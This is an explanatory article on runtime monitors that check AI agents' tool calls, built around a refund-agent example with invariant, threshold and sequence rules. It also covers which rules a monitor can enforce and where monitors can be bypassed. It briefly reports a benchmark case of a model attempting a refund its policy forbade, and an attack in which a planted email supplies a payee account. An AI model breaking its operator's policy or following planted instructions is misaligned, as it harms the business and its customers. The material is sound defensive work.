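# Hard invariants, threshold rules and sequence rules for checking what autonomous agents do

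## What the three kinds of rule check

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions, usually without a person approving each one. Most agents now use a language model, which reads a request, selects an action such as looking up a record or sending money, reads the result, and then selects the next action. An agent can take a harmful action before anyone has reviewed it, so developers often run a second program that checks each action against written rules. Most of these rules are of three kinds. Hard invariants state conditions that must hold at every step, threshold rules limit amounts and rates, and sequence rules constrain the order of actions.

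Runtime verification is the general practice of checking a single execution of a program against a written requirement, either while the program runs or from its log afterwards. The name dates from a workshop in 2001, and some of the early work, at NASA's Ames Research Center, checked Java programs. A full proof of correctness would cover every possible execution of a program. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats such a proof as impractical at present for systems that contain a large language model. Runtime verification covers only the execution at hand, but it works even when nobody can predict what the program will do next.

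### Between the proposed call and the tool

An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that other software makes available to it. Each tool call proposes one action and consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as a refund with an order number, an amount and a payment method. The trace is the ordered record of the agent's calls, their results and the messages around them. The monitor is a separate program that reads the trace and applies the rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads only the trace. It has no access to the model's internal reasoning, which the rules do not constrain.

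In a step without a monitor, the model writes text that contains a tool call. Ordinary software around the model extracts the call and passes it to the tool, the tool acts, and its output is added to the model's input for the next step. A monitor checks the call after the software has extracted it and before the tool acts. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this check as adding the proposed call to the end of the trace so far and testing whether the longer trace still satisfies the rules. If it does, the tool runs. If it doesn't, a rule fires before the money leaves the shop's account, and someone must have decided in advance what happens next.

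*Science of Security Historical Perspective* attributes this arrangement to Anderson in 1972, under the name "reference monitor". It says such a monitor needs control at every event the policy concerns, the power to block an event that would break the policy, and protection against tampering. An agent with a second, unmonitored route to the payment system can bypass the monitor, however good the rules are.

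An agent may break a rule even when the rule is in its instructions. Kamath and colleagues report a case from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, whose retail policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. A scripted customer had paid by credit card, demanded the refund through PayPal, and was ready to complain if the agent refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the leading models, had the policy in its instructions and attempted the PayPal refund anyway. With a monitor in place, the agent refused and passed the customer to a human. One scripted conversation is weak evidence of how often this happens, and newer models may well resist such pressure better, but the monitor's check gives the same result whichever model proposes the call.

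### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties one might prove about a program into safety properties, which require that something never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. For an agent that handles refunds, "the refunds on an order never total more than the customer paid" is a safety property, and "every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property.

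Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. Their version is more useful here because it depends on what a finite part of a trace can settle. Any execution that violates a safety property has an identifiable point after which every possible continuation also violates it. Once $80 has gone out on an order that cost $60, the agent has broken the rule, and nothing it does later can change that. A repayment would fix the accounts, but the overpayment would still be in the record. No finite trace reaches such a point for a liveness property. However long the customer has waited, the answer could still come at the next step.

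A monitor can report a safety violation at the step where the violation becomes certain. It can never report that a pure liveness property has failed, because it only ever has a finite trace. This limits which requirements it can enforce. Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

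### A refund agent with three rules

Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent has three tools: one authenticates a customer, one looks up an order, and one refunds a stated amount on a stated order to a stated payment method. The shop gives its monitor one rule of each kind, and all three are safety properties.

**Invariant I: a refund never exceeds what the customer paid on its order, and goes only to the original payment method.** A hard invariant is a condition that must hold at every step, with no permitted number of exceptions. The word comes from program proofs, where Lamport calls an assertion invariant if it is true throughout the program's execution. His worked example is a buffer with room for *b* messages: the number of messages in it must stay between 0 and *b* at all times. Rule I has the same shape, with the money refunded on an order in place of the messages and the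 price paid in place of *b*. (Earlier refunds on the same order count towards the total, or the agent could pay back a $60 order twice.)

To apply rule I, the monitor needs the price paid and the original payment method, and the trace may contain neither. Kamath and colleagues handle this with small read-only functions that query the shop's records just before the call runs. One compares the payment method in the proposed refund with the method on file for that order.

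**Threshold T: refunds total at most $500 in any 24 hours.** A threshold rule fires when a count, sum, rate or score passes a set limit. The window is the stretch of time or number of steps over which the rule counts. T's window is 24 hours, and it adds up refunds across all orders. The total can rise only when the agent pays a refund, so checking T before each refund covers every 24-hour window. The check adds the proposed refund to those paid in the previous 24 hours and compares the sum with $500.

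The limit in I is the amount the customer paid for the order, and any refund above it is wrong. Somebody at the shop chose the $500 limit in T and could have chosen $400, so a $501 refund isn't wrong just because it exceeds the limit.

Thresholds are also treated as their own kind for a technical reason. The usual logic for statements about the past deals with yes-or-no facts, such as whether an event happened earlier. *SoK* points out that this logic cannot aggregate numbers, so a rate over a rolling window needs either a special encoding or a richer language that can do sums.

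**Sequence rule S** requires the agent to authenticate the owner of an order before any refund on it. Sequence rules concern which actions must, or must not, come before or after others. S is a "must come before" rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives a well-known example of a "must not come after" rule: a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The paper's monitor for that rule needs only two states, so one bit of memory is enough to record the relevant history. It starts in the "no file read" state, where sending is allowed, and at the first read moves to a state where any attempt to send is a violation.

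S needs slightly more, because it links two actions through the order's owner. Authenticating Alice does not permit the agent to refund Bob's order. Kamath and colleagues write a similar rule for τ-bench, about looking up order details instead of refunding orders. It requires that an earlier lookup of the user succeeded, that the order exists, and that the user found is the order's owner. A rule that checked only whether the agent had called the authentication tool would accept a failed login.

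### Five traces

The five short traces below show what the three rules do. In each trace, every refund goes to the original payment method, and there were no refunds in the 24 hours before the trace starts.

| Trace | What happens | I | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent authenticates the owner, then refunds $80 on a $60 order | **fires** | quiet | quiet |
| B | The agent makes seven valid $80 refunds within 24 hours, authenticating each owner first | quiet | **fires** at the seventh | quiet |
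| C | The agent makes one valid $80 refund without authenticating anyone | quiet | quiet | **fires** |
| D | The agent authenticates the owner, then makes one valid $80 refund | quiet | quiet | quiet |
| E | As in D, but the customer has invented the reason for the refund | quiet | quiet | quiet |

In A, the $80 refund is $20 more than the $60 order price. It passes T because $80 is far below the $500 limit, and it passes S because the right person logged in. Lowering T's limit wouldn't be a sensible way to catch this error, because T doesn't take the order price into account. A limit low enough to block an $80 refund on a $60 order would also block an $80 refund on an $80 order.

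Each refund in B is correct on its own. The first six total $480, and the seventh would bring the total to $560. If the monitor checked only I and S, the agent could keep issuing refunds like these without being stopped. The threshold rule, T, detects only that money is leaving faster than the shop is comfortable with. It fires whether the seven refunds go to a thief with seven stolen accounts or to seven honest customers who bought kettles from the same faulty batch.

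C and D contain the same refund call with the same arguments. C is a violation even if the customer is the real owner and the money goes to the right person, because the agent paid without checking, and the next person to ask might be somebody else. Authenticating the customer afterwards doesn't fix this. Anyone who looked only at the final outcome would grade C and D the same. *AgentLTL* (2026) makes this point with two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. The runs have the same prompt and final answer but different traces, and a test of answer correctness passes both.

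Kekatos and colleagues describe a higher-stakes pair of runs from the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. In both runs the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run the payee's account number appears among the past transactions. In the attacked run it appears only in an email that the attacker planted. The transfer alone looks normal in both runs, but they differ in where the account number came from.

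This is a problem for a common way of guarding agents. Kekatos and colleagues list typical rules: refuse a payment above a certain amount, allow only the tools on a list, and ask the user before any deletion. Each uses only the pending call and, at most, a flag from earlier in the session. A rule that checks only the pending call would stop the refund in A if it could look up the order, but it would allow all seven refunds in B and the one in C.

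E is the failure that gets past all three rules. The customer logs in as herself, asks for a refund on her own $80 order, and falsely claims that the kettle arrived broken. The agent pays $80 back to her card. Better-written versions of I, T and S wouldn't help. If the honest customer in D had sent the same message, the two traces would match word for word, and a monitor whose verdict depends only on the trace and the order record would have to give the same verdict on both. To tell them apart, the shop needs other evidence, such as an inspection of the returned kettle.

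Many failures, like E, can't be detected from the pattern of calls. Kekatos and colleagues put rules that depend on the meaning of free text in a separate class, which they say this sort of monitor can't check. They also ran five general-purpose rules, each requiring approval before some type of risky action, on R-Judge, a collection of agent records labeled safe or unsafe. The rules fired on 71 of the 301 unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of the 270 safe ones (16.3%), a small difference. Their explanation is that most of the unsafe records involve things like privacy leaks, misinformation and bad advice, where the harm is in what the text means. Rules written for each domain would presumably do somewhat better, though probably not by much on cases like these.

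Kekatos and colleagues conclude that structural rules need some check on meaning alongside them. Such a check only partly addresses E. A second language model that reads the customer's message might detect a clumsy or inconsistent story, but it has much less evidence to work with when the message is exactly what a customer with a broken kettle would write.

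## Deciding which kind of rule a requirement needs

Requirements are rarely written as rules. A shop manager might write "don't let the bot give money away" or "make sure people are who they say they are", and someone has to turn each of these into a condition the monitor can check. That person first names the step that would be wrong, which for the refund agent is nearly always a refund, then asks four questions about that step in order, stopping at the first yes.

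1. Would one such step be wrong whatever came before it, given the records as they stand now? Then the requirement needs an invariant.
2. Would each step be acceptable alone, with only the number, sum or rate of them wrong? Then it needs a threshold rule.
3. Does an earlier step, or the lack of one, make this step wrong? Then it needs a sequence rule.
4. Does the wrong lie in the meaning of a text, or show only when someone compares many runs? Then none of the three kinds will do.

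This order puts the simplest rules first. An invariant needs no stored history and no chosen threshold, so a requirement that can be written as an invariant shouldn't be written as a threshold or sequence rule.

The words "given the records as they stand now" allow a rule to depend on past events, as long as the current records contain the information it needs. Rule I, for example, counts earlier refunds on the same order. If the order record contains a running total of the money paid back, the monitor can look up that total and doesn't need to know when or why the money was refunded.

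The table sorts eight requirements from different automated systems.

| System | Requirement | What makes a step wrong | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drone | Stay inside the permitted area | Its position now | Invariant |
| File store | Nobody opens a file without a current right to it | The rights in force now | Invariant |
| Login service | Fewer than 100 failed logins from one address in six minutes | How many there are | Threshold |
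| Company network | No address makes 50 or more connections to 25 or more different ports in six minutes | How many connections and ports there are | Threshold |
| Office agent | No irreversible action on an object without earlier approval for that object | The missing approval | Sequence |
| Login service | No login for three time units after a failed one | The recent failure | Sequence |
| Medical chatbot | No misleading advice | What the text means | None |
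| Web service | Average response time over all runs below 10 milliseconds | The other runs | None |

The drone is the easiest case. It must stay inside a boundary, known as a geofence, and a single position outside is a violation, whatever route the drone took to get there. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) includes a monitor for a geofence.

The kind of rule a requirement needs depends partly on which records the monitor can consult. Schneider writes the file-store policy for a monitor that stores the current set of users, files and rights, and updates the set whenever somebody grants or removes a right. This monitor can check a request by looking up the right. If it didn't store the set, the same requirement would need a sequence rule, which checks that somebody granted the right earlier and nobody has removed it since.

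The approval requirement comes from Kekatos and colleagues and has the same form as rule S. The ban on logins after a failure comes from Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*. It is a sequence rule even though it contains a number, because the number sets how long the ban lasts after a failure, and a single login during that time breaks the rule. "Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval first" is also a sequence rule, because the $200 only determines which refunds need the earlier approval.

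### The same split in security monitoring

People who search computer logs for signs of a break-in sort their rules in much the same way. *Choose the right rule type*, a guide from the search and security software company Elastic, gives users a list of questions to work through in order. It recommends an event correlation rule for an ordered sequence or a missing event, a threshold rule for a volume of events that crosses a limit, and a plain query on single events as the fallback. The two login and network thresholds in the table are worked examples from Elastic's *Threshold rules*, which also recommends a query if one matching event is enough and an event correlation rule if the order matters. Elastic's *Event correlation (EQL) rules* recommends threshold rules for counting events.

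Elastic's list covers the order of events before amounts, and single events last. This is nearly the reverse of the order given here, but the two should agree on most requirements. For example, under Elastic's list, "ten failed logins followed by a successful one" immediately calls for event correlation. In the order given here, a threshold rule is considered first but doesn't fit, because ten failures alone aren't what the rule needs to catch, so the next step is to consider a sequence rule.

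Sigma, an open format for writing detection rules that work across different logging systems, has a comparable division. A basic Sigma rule matches single events. Version 2.0 of the format adds rules that correlate several events, and Graylog's *Sigma Specification 2.0* lists four types:

- An event count fires on, for instance, more than 50 failed logins in three minutes.
- A value count fires on the number of different values, such as failed logins on more than 50 different accounts in a day.
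- Temporal proximity requires several rules to match within the same stretch of time, in any order.
- Ordered temporal proximity requires them to match in a stated order. Graylog's *Sigma Rules* gives the example of a user who disables the antivirus software and then downloads an executable file.

Counts of events and values are threshold rules, and the ordered type is a sequence rule. The unordered type doesn't fit neatly into either category, but for an agent's monitor it is probably simplest to treat it as a sequence rule that accepts the steps in any order.

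Elastic's rule types resemble these three kinds, but only loosely. A single-event query looks for one known sign of trouble in a log, whereas an invariant must hold at every step and may need data from outside the trace. Elastic also has seven rule types, including one that uses machine learning to flag deviations nobody can define exactly and one that fires when a value appears for the first time within a chosen stretch of history. Elastic's rules raise alerts about events already in the log (its examples run every five minutes), so the people who write them can ignore whether anyone could have blocked the event.

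### Rewriting T and S as invariants

The three kinds of rule aren't logically separate, as the file store example suggests. Strictly, an invariant is a condition on a system's current state. T and S depend on history, so neither is an invariant of the shop's records alone, but each becomes one if the monitor stores the relevant history as part of the state.

For T, the monitor stores a list *L* of recent refunds, each with its time and amount, and a running total *c*. The list starts empty and *c* starts at 0. When the agent proposes a refund of *r* dollars at time *t*, the monitor does the following:

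1. It deletes from *L* every refund made 24 hours or more before *t*, and subtracts those amounts from *c*.
2. It computes *c* + *r*.
3. If *c* + *r* ≤ 500, it lets the refund through, adds the pair (*t*, *r*) to *L* and sets *c* to *c* + *r*. Otherwise it refuses the refund and leaves *L* and *c* as they are.

The invariant is *c* ≤ 500. Just after each refund, *c* equals the sum of the refunds in the last 24 hours, so the invariant holds at those moments if and only if T does. Between refunds, *c* may include refunds made more than 24 hours ago, so it can be too high but never too low. In trace B, *c* is 480 after six refunds, and the monitor refuses the seventh.

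T needs the list as well as the total, because each amount has to be subtracted from the total at its own time. A limit on the total since the agent's first day would need only the total.

The construction for S uses a finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and a table δ that gives the next state, δ(*q*, *a*), for each state *q* and event *a*. One state is called "violated", and no event leads out of it. The monitor also stores the automaton's current state in a variable *q*, which begins at the starting state and changes to δ(*q*, *a*) at each event *a*. The invariant is *q* ≠ violated. Since *q* reaches "violated" at exactly the step where the sequence rule first fails, the invariant and the sequence rule accept the same traces.

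S links the login to the owner of the order, so the monitor needs one copy of the automaton for each customer. The table gives the transition function δ for a single customer, who starts in the state "unknown".

| Current state | This customer logs in successfully | The agent refunds one of this customer's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Authenticated | **Violated** |
| Authenticated | Authenticated | Authenticated |
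| Violated | Violated | Violated |

All other events leave the state unchanged. Alice's login changes only her state, so a refund on Bob's order would still move Bob's state from "unknown" to "violated". A monitor that checks calls before they run computes the next state and refuses the call if that state is "violated". The stored state is therefore never "violated", and one bit per customer is enough to record it.

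Schneider uses the same technique to write policies compactly. Variables hold the automaton's current state, and each transition becomes a guarded command, which is a test followed by an update. The test may use only the current event and the stored variables, so the monitor never has to search back through the trace.

The trick works for every safety property if memory is unlimited. A monitor could store the entire trace, which would make "no violation has become certain so far" a condition on its current state. Some safety properties do need memory that grows without limit. Schneider's example is a rule that a variable must equal the sum of all its earlier values at every step, but he doubts that policies in real systems need much storage. T doesn't need much, because the refunds in *L* total at most $500 and each is at least one cent, so the list can never exceed 50,000 entries. For a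 shop that sells kettles, it will have perhaps a dozen.

The three names are still worth keeping, because the rules demand different work from the people who write and maintain them.

| | What the monitor stores | What someone must choose | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | Nothing beyond the order records | Nothing numerical, since the limit comes from the order | The condition omits a legitimate case, or the record is out of date |
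| **T** | Each refund in the last 24 hours | The limit, the window and what to count together | The rule blocks a busy honest day, or misses a slow loss |
| **S** | One bit per customer | Which events count as a login and as a refund | An action of the same kind under another name escapes the rule |

An error in I might make the monitor refuse a $65 refund that the shop owes a customer, $60 for the kettle and $5 for return postage, because the customer paid only $60. Adjusting a number can't fix that, because the condition itself is wrong. An error in T is usually in the number or the grouping. Elastic lets the author of a threshold rule count all events together or separately for each value of a field, and a limit that suits one agent's total would be far too loose for a single customer.

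Most of the risk in a sequence rule lies in how its events are defined. Schneider warns that a ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" includes every way to send a message, some of which may be buried deep in the system. If the shop later gives its agent a tool that issues store credit, S will not apply to that tool until someone adds the tool to the definition of a refund.

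### Shape and severity

In "hard invariant", "hard" means that the rule has no override. No manager can approve an exception, and the rule doesn't allow two or three a month. This doesn't affect what the monitor computes, so the kind of rule (invariant, threshold or sequence) and its severity are separate decisions.

A threshold can be hard. The shop's owner might decide that nobody may approve refunds beyond $500 in 24 hours, and the monitor would then refuse the seventh refund in trace B even if the manager wanted to approve it. The rule is still a threshold because somebody chose the $500 limit. A softer version of T would hold the seventh refund until the manager approves it. An invariant can also be advisory. "Every refund carries a reason code" can be checked at each step without any history, but a shop could reasonably allow a refund without a code and note the omission in the log.

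Elastic's rule format has a field for severity, separate from the rule type. Its example threshold rule for failed logins has severity "high" and a risk score of 73, while the one for port scans has "medium" and 47. Its event correlation examples also use "high" and "medium". Severity in Elastic ranks alerts, though, and doesn't determine whether anyone may override the rule.

People easily confuse shape with severity when a requirement feels important. If the shop files the $500 limit under invariants because the money matters, staff may forget that somebody chose the number, and nobody will revisit it when sales double. The opposite mistake is to treat I as a threshold because the manager sometimes approves a goodwill payment above the price. Someone will then tune it, and "up to 5% over" will become normal for every order. It would be better to keep I unchanged and write the goodwill payment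 as a named exception that requires the manager's approval.

### What a monitor can enforce

A requirement can be clearly defined and still be impossible for any monitor to enforce. Schneider argued that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if its only power is to stop a run that is about to break a policy.

A monitor can enforce a requirement only if the requirement meets three conditions. First, a single run must be able to satisfy or break it by itself, because the monitor has access only to the current run. Second, the requirement can't depend on future steps, because the monitor has no information about them. If the run so far breaks the requirement, the monitor has to stop it there, even though a later step might have corrected the problem, because the run could end before that step. Third, the monitor must be able to reject any bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider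 shows that a requirement that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

The second condition has consequences for "the agent reverses any overpayment". A monitor that can only stop the run can't allow an $80 refund on a $60 order and wait for the agent to recover the $20. It has to block the overpayment, which means that it enforces something stricter, namely the limit in I. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter policy always enforces the looser one too, but at the price of stopping runs that were acceptable. A monitor that blocks every action takes this to its limit. (Monitors that can also alter or insert actions can enforce somewhat more.)

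#### Requirements that compare runs

The condition about single runs excludes hyperproperties, which Clarkson and Schneider (2009) define in *Hyperproperties* as properties of sets of runs. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) lists information flow, knowledge and robustness among the concepts that require them.

Suppose the shop requires that a customer's surname must not influence the agent's decision. The trace shows that the agent refused Ms Okafor's request, but it can't show what the agent would have done if Ms Smith had sent the same message. The monitor therefore can't check the requirement, however much of the trace it stores. Schneider argues more generally that whether information flows from one variable to another in a given run depends partly on the values the second variable takes in other possible runs.

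Averages can behave the same way. Wayne, in *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties*, contrasts a maximum response time of 10 milliseconds with an average of 10 milliseconds. The maximum is a safety property because a single slow response violates it. The same response doesn't show that an average over all runs is too high, since fast responses elsewhere might make up for it. But a monitor can compute an average over the last hundred responses in one trace at each step and compare it with a limit, so that kind of average makes an ordinary threshold rule. Anyone with an average in their requirements should ask which kind its author meant, though in most cases it is probably the kind a monitor can check.

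To check the surname requirement, the shop can test the agent outside live operation by running the same request many times with different surnames and comparing the results. Alternatively, it can enforce a stricter rule on single runs, such as that the agent never reads the surname before it decides. Schneider notes that monitors which claim to prevent information flow take this second approach, enforcing a policy that implies the absence of the flow but isn't equivalent to it. The stricter rule would also block runs in which the agent read the surname and ignored it. It would miss the surname in a message that the customer signed with her full name, unless the shop removed the signature first.

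#### Events that a monitor can only observe

A monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because the rule has definitely been broken once the time runs out. But stopping the program can't prevent the violation, because time keeps passing.

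Basin and colleagues generalized this exception by dividing events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and only observable ones, which it can detect but not prevent. A clock tick is only observable, and for many monitors so is an administrator's change to a user's permissions. The monitor can enforce a requirement only if every event that could complete a violation is controllable.

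Two policies from their paper show the difference. The first bans logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it because every violation ends with a login, which the monitor can block until enough time has passed, even though it can't prevent the failure or the clock tick. A monitor can't enforce the second policy, which requires the system to deliver something within three time units of a request. After three ticks without a delivery, the system is still within its limit. The fourth tick violates the policy, and the monitor can't prevent it.

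The practical test is which event completes the violation. For I, T and S it is always a refund, which the monitor can block. T passes even though it depends on the clock, because time passing can only lower the total. It would fail if the $500 limit also covered refunds that human staff pay through another system. If the agent had already refunded $450, a $100 staff refund would take the total to $550, and the agent's monitor could only report it and block the agent's next refund.

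For a rule as small as S, a person can answer the question by reading its transition table. For larger rules, Basin and colleagues show that a program can answer it whenever a finite automaton can check the rule, although the computation needed may grow very quickly with the size of the automaton. They also prove that no general method exists for rules that need a context-free grammar, which can describe unlimited nesting.

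The refund shop might well want the agent to answer every refund request within 24 hours. The deadline makes this a safety property, unlike "every customer eventually gets an answer", so the monitor can report a failure as soon as it happens. But the monitor can't prevent a failure, because blocking the agent's calls doesn't extend the deadline and makes the agent even less likely to answer.

Counting steps instead of hours makes the rule enforceable, as Schneider observes about waiting times, but enforcing it may not achieve its purpose. If the agent must answer a customer within ten tool calls and has not done so, the monitor can refuse the eleventh call, but the customer still has no answer.

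A more useful fix is to ban a specific action. The shop could forbid the agent from opening a new conversation while any request has waited more than 20 hours. The agent can break this rule only by opening a conversation, which the monitor can block. This doesn't guarantee an answer by hour 24, but it leaves the agent with little to do except answer waiting requests, and the same condition can trigger an alert to staff while four hours remain.

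## Writing hard invariants

The shop's rule I is an English sentence, and the monitor needs a condition it can compute. Getting from one to the other takes five steps, which are the same for any hard invariant:

1. Name the effect or state that must never occur.
2. Find every tool that can produce it.
3. Write the condition that rules it out, using the call's arguments and the system's records.
4. Check the condition before the tool runs.
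5. Refuse the call if the monitor can't read a record it needs.

### Rule I in full

The forbidden effect in rule I is that a customer gets back more than she paid for an order, or that the money goes anywhere except her original payment method. The wording deliberately leaves out the tools, because writing "The refund tool must not receive too large an amount" would mean assuming the answer to step 2 before doing that step.

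Only one of the agent's three tools, the refund tool, moves money. The developer should still write down whether each tool does, because someone will have to review the list again when the shop adds a fourth.

For step 3, let *P* be the price the customer paid for the order, *R* the amount already refunded on it, and *M* the original payment method. The agent proposes to refund an amount *a* to a method *m*. The monitor allows the refund only if all of these hold:

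- *a* > 0
- *R* + *a* ≤ *P*
- *m* = *M*

The condition *a* > 0 is easy to forget. If the payment system accepted a negative refund, *R* would fall and leave room for an overpayment later. The sign in *R* + *a* ≤ *P* has to be ≤, not <, because a full refund is legitimate. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon Web Services, makes a similar mistake. It states that refunds must be "$500 or less", but its policy requires an amount below 500, which would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

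*P*, *R* and *M* have to come from the order record, not from the call, because the model writes the call's arguments. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes this distinction for a discount rule: the customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the model. A later example in the same article refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but takes the order date from the call. If the agent had the date wrong, or a customer had misled it, the rule could allow a refund on an older order.

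Suppose the agent proposes the refund in trace A, $80 on a $60 order, to the customer's own card. The monitor then does the following:

1. It holds the call and takes the order number from it.
2. It reads *P*, *R* and *M* from the order database, through a function that can't change the records. Here *P* is $60, *R* is $0 and *M* is the customer's card.
3. If the database doesn't respond, has no such order or lacks any of the three values, the monitor refuses the call.
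4. Otherwise it tests the conditions. Since 0 + 80 ≤ 60 is false, it refuses the call.

A $60 refund would meet all the conditions. The monitor would pass the call on, and the payment system would pay the refund and add $60 to *R*.

Refusing the call when the lookup fails makes the rule fail closed, which means that the monitor refuses an action when it can't tell whether the action is allowed. Letting the refund through would disable the rule whenever the records were unavailable. With a rule that fails closed, an hour's outage of the order database also stops refunds for an hour, but most refunds can wait that long.

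### Conditions on the call and on the resulting state

The condition *R* + *a* ≤ *P* checks the state the order would be in after the refund. If the agent tries to refund a $60 order in full twice, the condition blocks the second refund because 60 + 60 is more than 60. A simpler rule that compared only the proposed amount with the price, *a* ≤ *P*, would allow both refunds.

Conditions that check only the call are still useful when its arguments are enough to decide whether to allow it, as with an email address outside the company or a file path outside the agent's folder. These conditions need no lookup, so they keep working during an outage. But when the effects of several calls add up, the condition has to describe the resulting state.

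### Why the condition keeps holding

The monitor checks one refund at a time, but the shop wants to know that *R* ≤ *P* holds for every order at every moment. The shop can prove this by induction from the individual checks. An invariant is inductive if it holds at the start and every permitted action preserves it.

When a customer places an order, *R* is 0, so *R* ≤ *P* holds. If it holds before an action, it also holds afterwards. Authenticating a customer and looking up an order change neither number. A refund of *a* goes ahead only if *R* + *a* ≤ *P*, and *R* + *a* is the new value of *R*. So *R* ≤ *P* holds after any number of actions, in any order. The developer has to check only one case per tool instead of every possible trace, and the argument doesn't depend on which actions the model takes.

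The weaker rule *a* ≤ *P* fails this test. If *R* and *P* are both 60, the rule permits a refund of 60, which raises *R* to 120.

The test has to cover every tool that changes any value in the condition, even if the tool pays out no money. Suppose the shop adds a tool that removes an item from an order and lowers *P* by the item's price. If the agent has already refunded a $60 order in full and then removes a $20 item, *P* drops to 40 while *R* stays at 60. The new tool needs its own check that *R* is at most the new price.

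A condition can also be true in practice without being inductive. Suppose the monitor keeps its own total *c* of the refunds on an order, instead of reading *R*, and allows a refund of *a* if *c* + *a* ≤ *P*. As long as *c* and *R* start at 0 and grow together, *R* ≤ *P* always holds. But *R* ≤ *P* alone doesn't rule out a state where *R* is 60 and *c* is 0, and in that state the monitor would allow another $60 refund. The proof needs the stronger condition that *c* = *R* and *c* ≤ *P*. In practice, if somebody restarts the monitor and *c* goes back to 0, *R* ≤ *P* is no longer guaranteed.

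The argument covers only the actions that the monitor checks, so whether every action reaches the monitor matters as much as the condition. Changes made elsewhere can break the invariant. A member of staff might refund the order through another system, or the customer's bank might reverse the original payment, and a total that only the monitor updates would include neither. The best fix is for every system that pays customers to write to the same order record, and for the monitor to read *R* from there. If an outside party such as the bank can't write to the record, the shop has to copy its payments in, and *R* will be out of date until then.

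### The gap between check and execution

Even a correct record can change after the monitor has read it and before the tool acts. Two refund calls on the same $60 order, made at the same moment, could both read *R* as 0, both pass and pay out $120 in total. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. The running total in rule T has the same problem.

Agents are prone to acting on information that has changed since they read it, because the model runs between one call and the next. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined the 66 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark that need at least two tool calls and don't involve planted instructions. Labeling by hand, they found 56 with a possible gap, where an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. A review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for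 AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that later work found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defenses. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans cut the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. The second defense was a monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools, which GPT-4o had picked out from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25% of the vulnerable tasks on the benchmark's own call sequences and 14% on the agent's. The third defense combined the two calls into one tool, so the model no longer ran between them. This cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the tasks where they measured it. With all three defenses, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks out of 66.

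A monitor that looks up the order just before the refund already has a short gap, because no model runs between its lookup and the payment. But 0.07 seconds is plenty of time for another program to write to a database. To close the gap, the shop has to make the check and the update a single operation that nothing else can interrupt. For the refund agent this could work as follows:

1. The monitor locks the order's record, so that no other program can change it.
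2. It reads *P*, *R* and *M* and tests the conditions.
3. If they hold, it adds *a* to *R* at once and then releases the lock.
4. The payment system sends the money.
5. If the payment definitely failed, the monitor subtracts *a* from *R* again.

Adding the amount before the payment matters because no lock can cover both the shop's database and the card network. Between steps 3 and 5, *R* may be higher than the amount the customer has received, but it's never lower. At worst, the monitor briefly refuses a refund that it should allow.

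### Tool names and effects

A version of rule I that names only the refund tool would not cover a new store-credit tool, and neither would rule S. The agent could refund $60 to the customer's card and then issue $60 of credit for the same order.

The remedy is to define the rule by an action's effect. Each tool gets an entry that records whether it gives value to a customer and, if so, which arguments hold the order, the amount and the destination. Rule I then applies to every tool recorded as giving value, and the monitor refuses any unclassified tool. Classifying the tools also reveals decisions that the shop might otherwise have missed. For example, rule I would refuse every store credit, because credit isn't the original payment method. The shop may want that, or it may want to add credit as an allowed destination and count it towards *R*.

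The alternative is to put the rule on the permission that all such tools need. If every payment and credit goes through one function that applies the condition, and the agent's tools have no other access to the shop's money, the names and number of the tools no longer matter.

Permissions are the better choice when a tool can do almost anything, such as a tool that runs code. Most programming languages have several commands that delete files, and a rule that searches the code for one will miss the others. If the operating system denies the agent's account permission to delete the files, none of those commands will work.

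### Permitted and forbidden lists

A rule can allow only the actions it lists, or allow everything except the actions it lists. When a list of permitted actions is incomplete, the rule blocks something legitimate and somebody usually complains, but a harmful action missing from a list of forbidden ones gets through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Rule I uses a permitted list with one entry, the original payment method. A rule that only banned PayPal would have blocked the refund that the scripted customer in τ-bench demanded, but it would have allowed a bank transfer to a stranger.

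A permitted list is therefore the safer default for an invariant. A forbidden list works well for making firm exceptions to a broad permission, such as "the agent may read any order except those under legal review", as long as the exceptions are few and somebody knows them all.

### AgentSpec

Several research groups and companies have built languages for rules like these. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), presented at the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, describes one. Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. In the paper's first example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the model reconsider.

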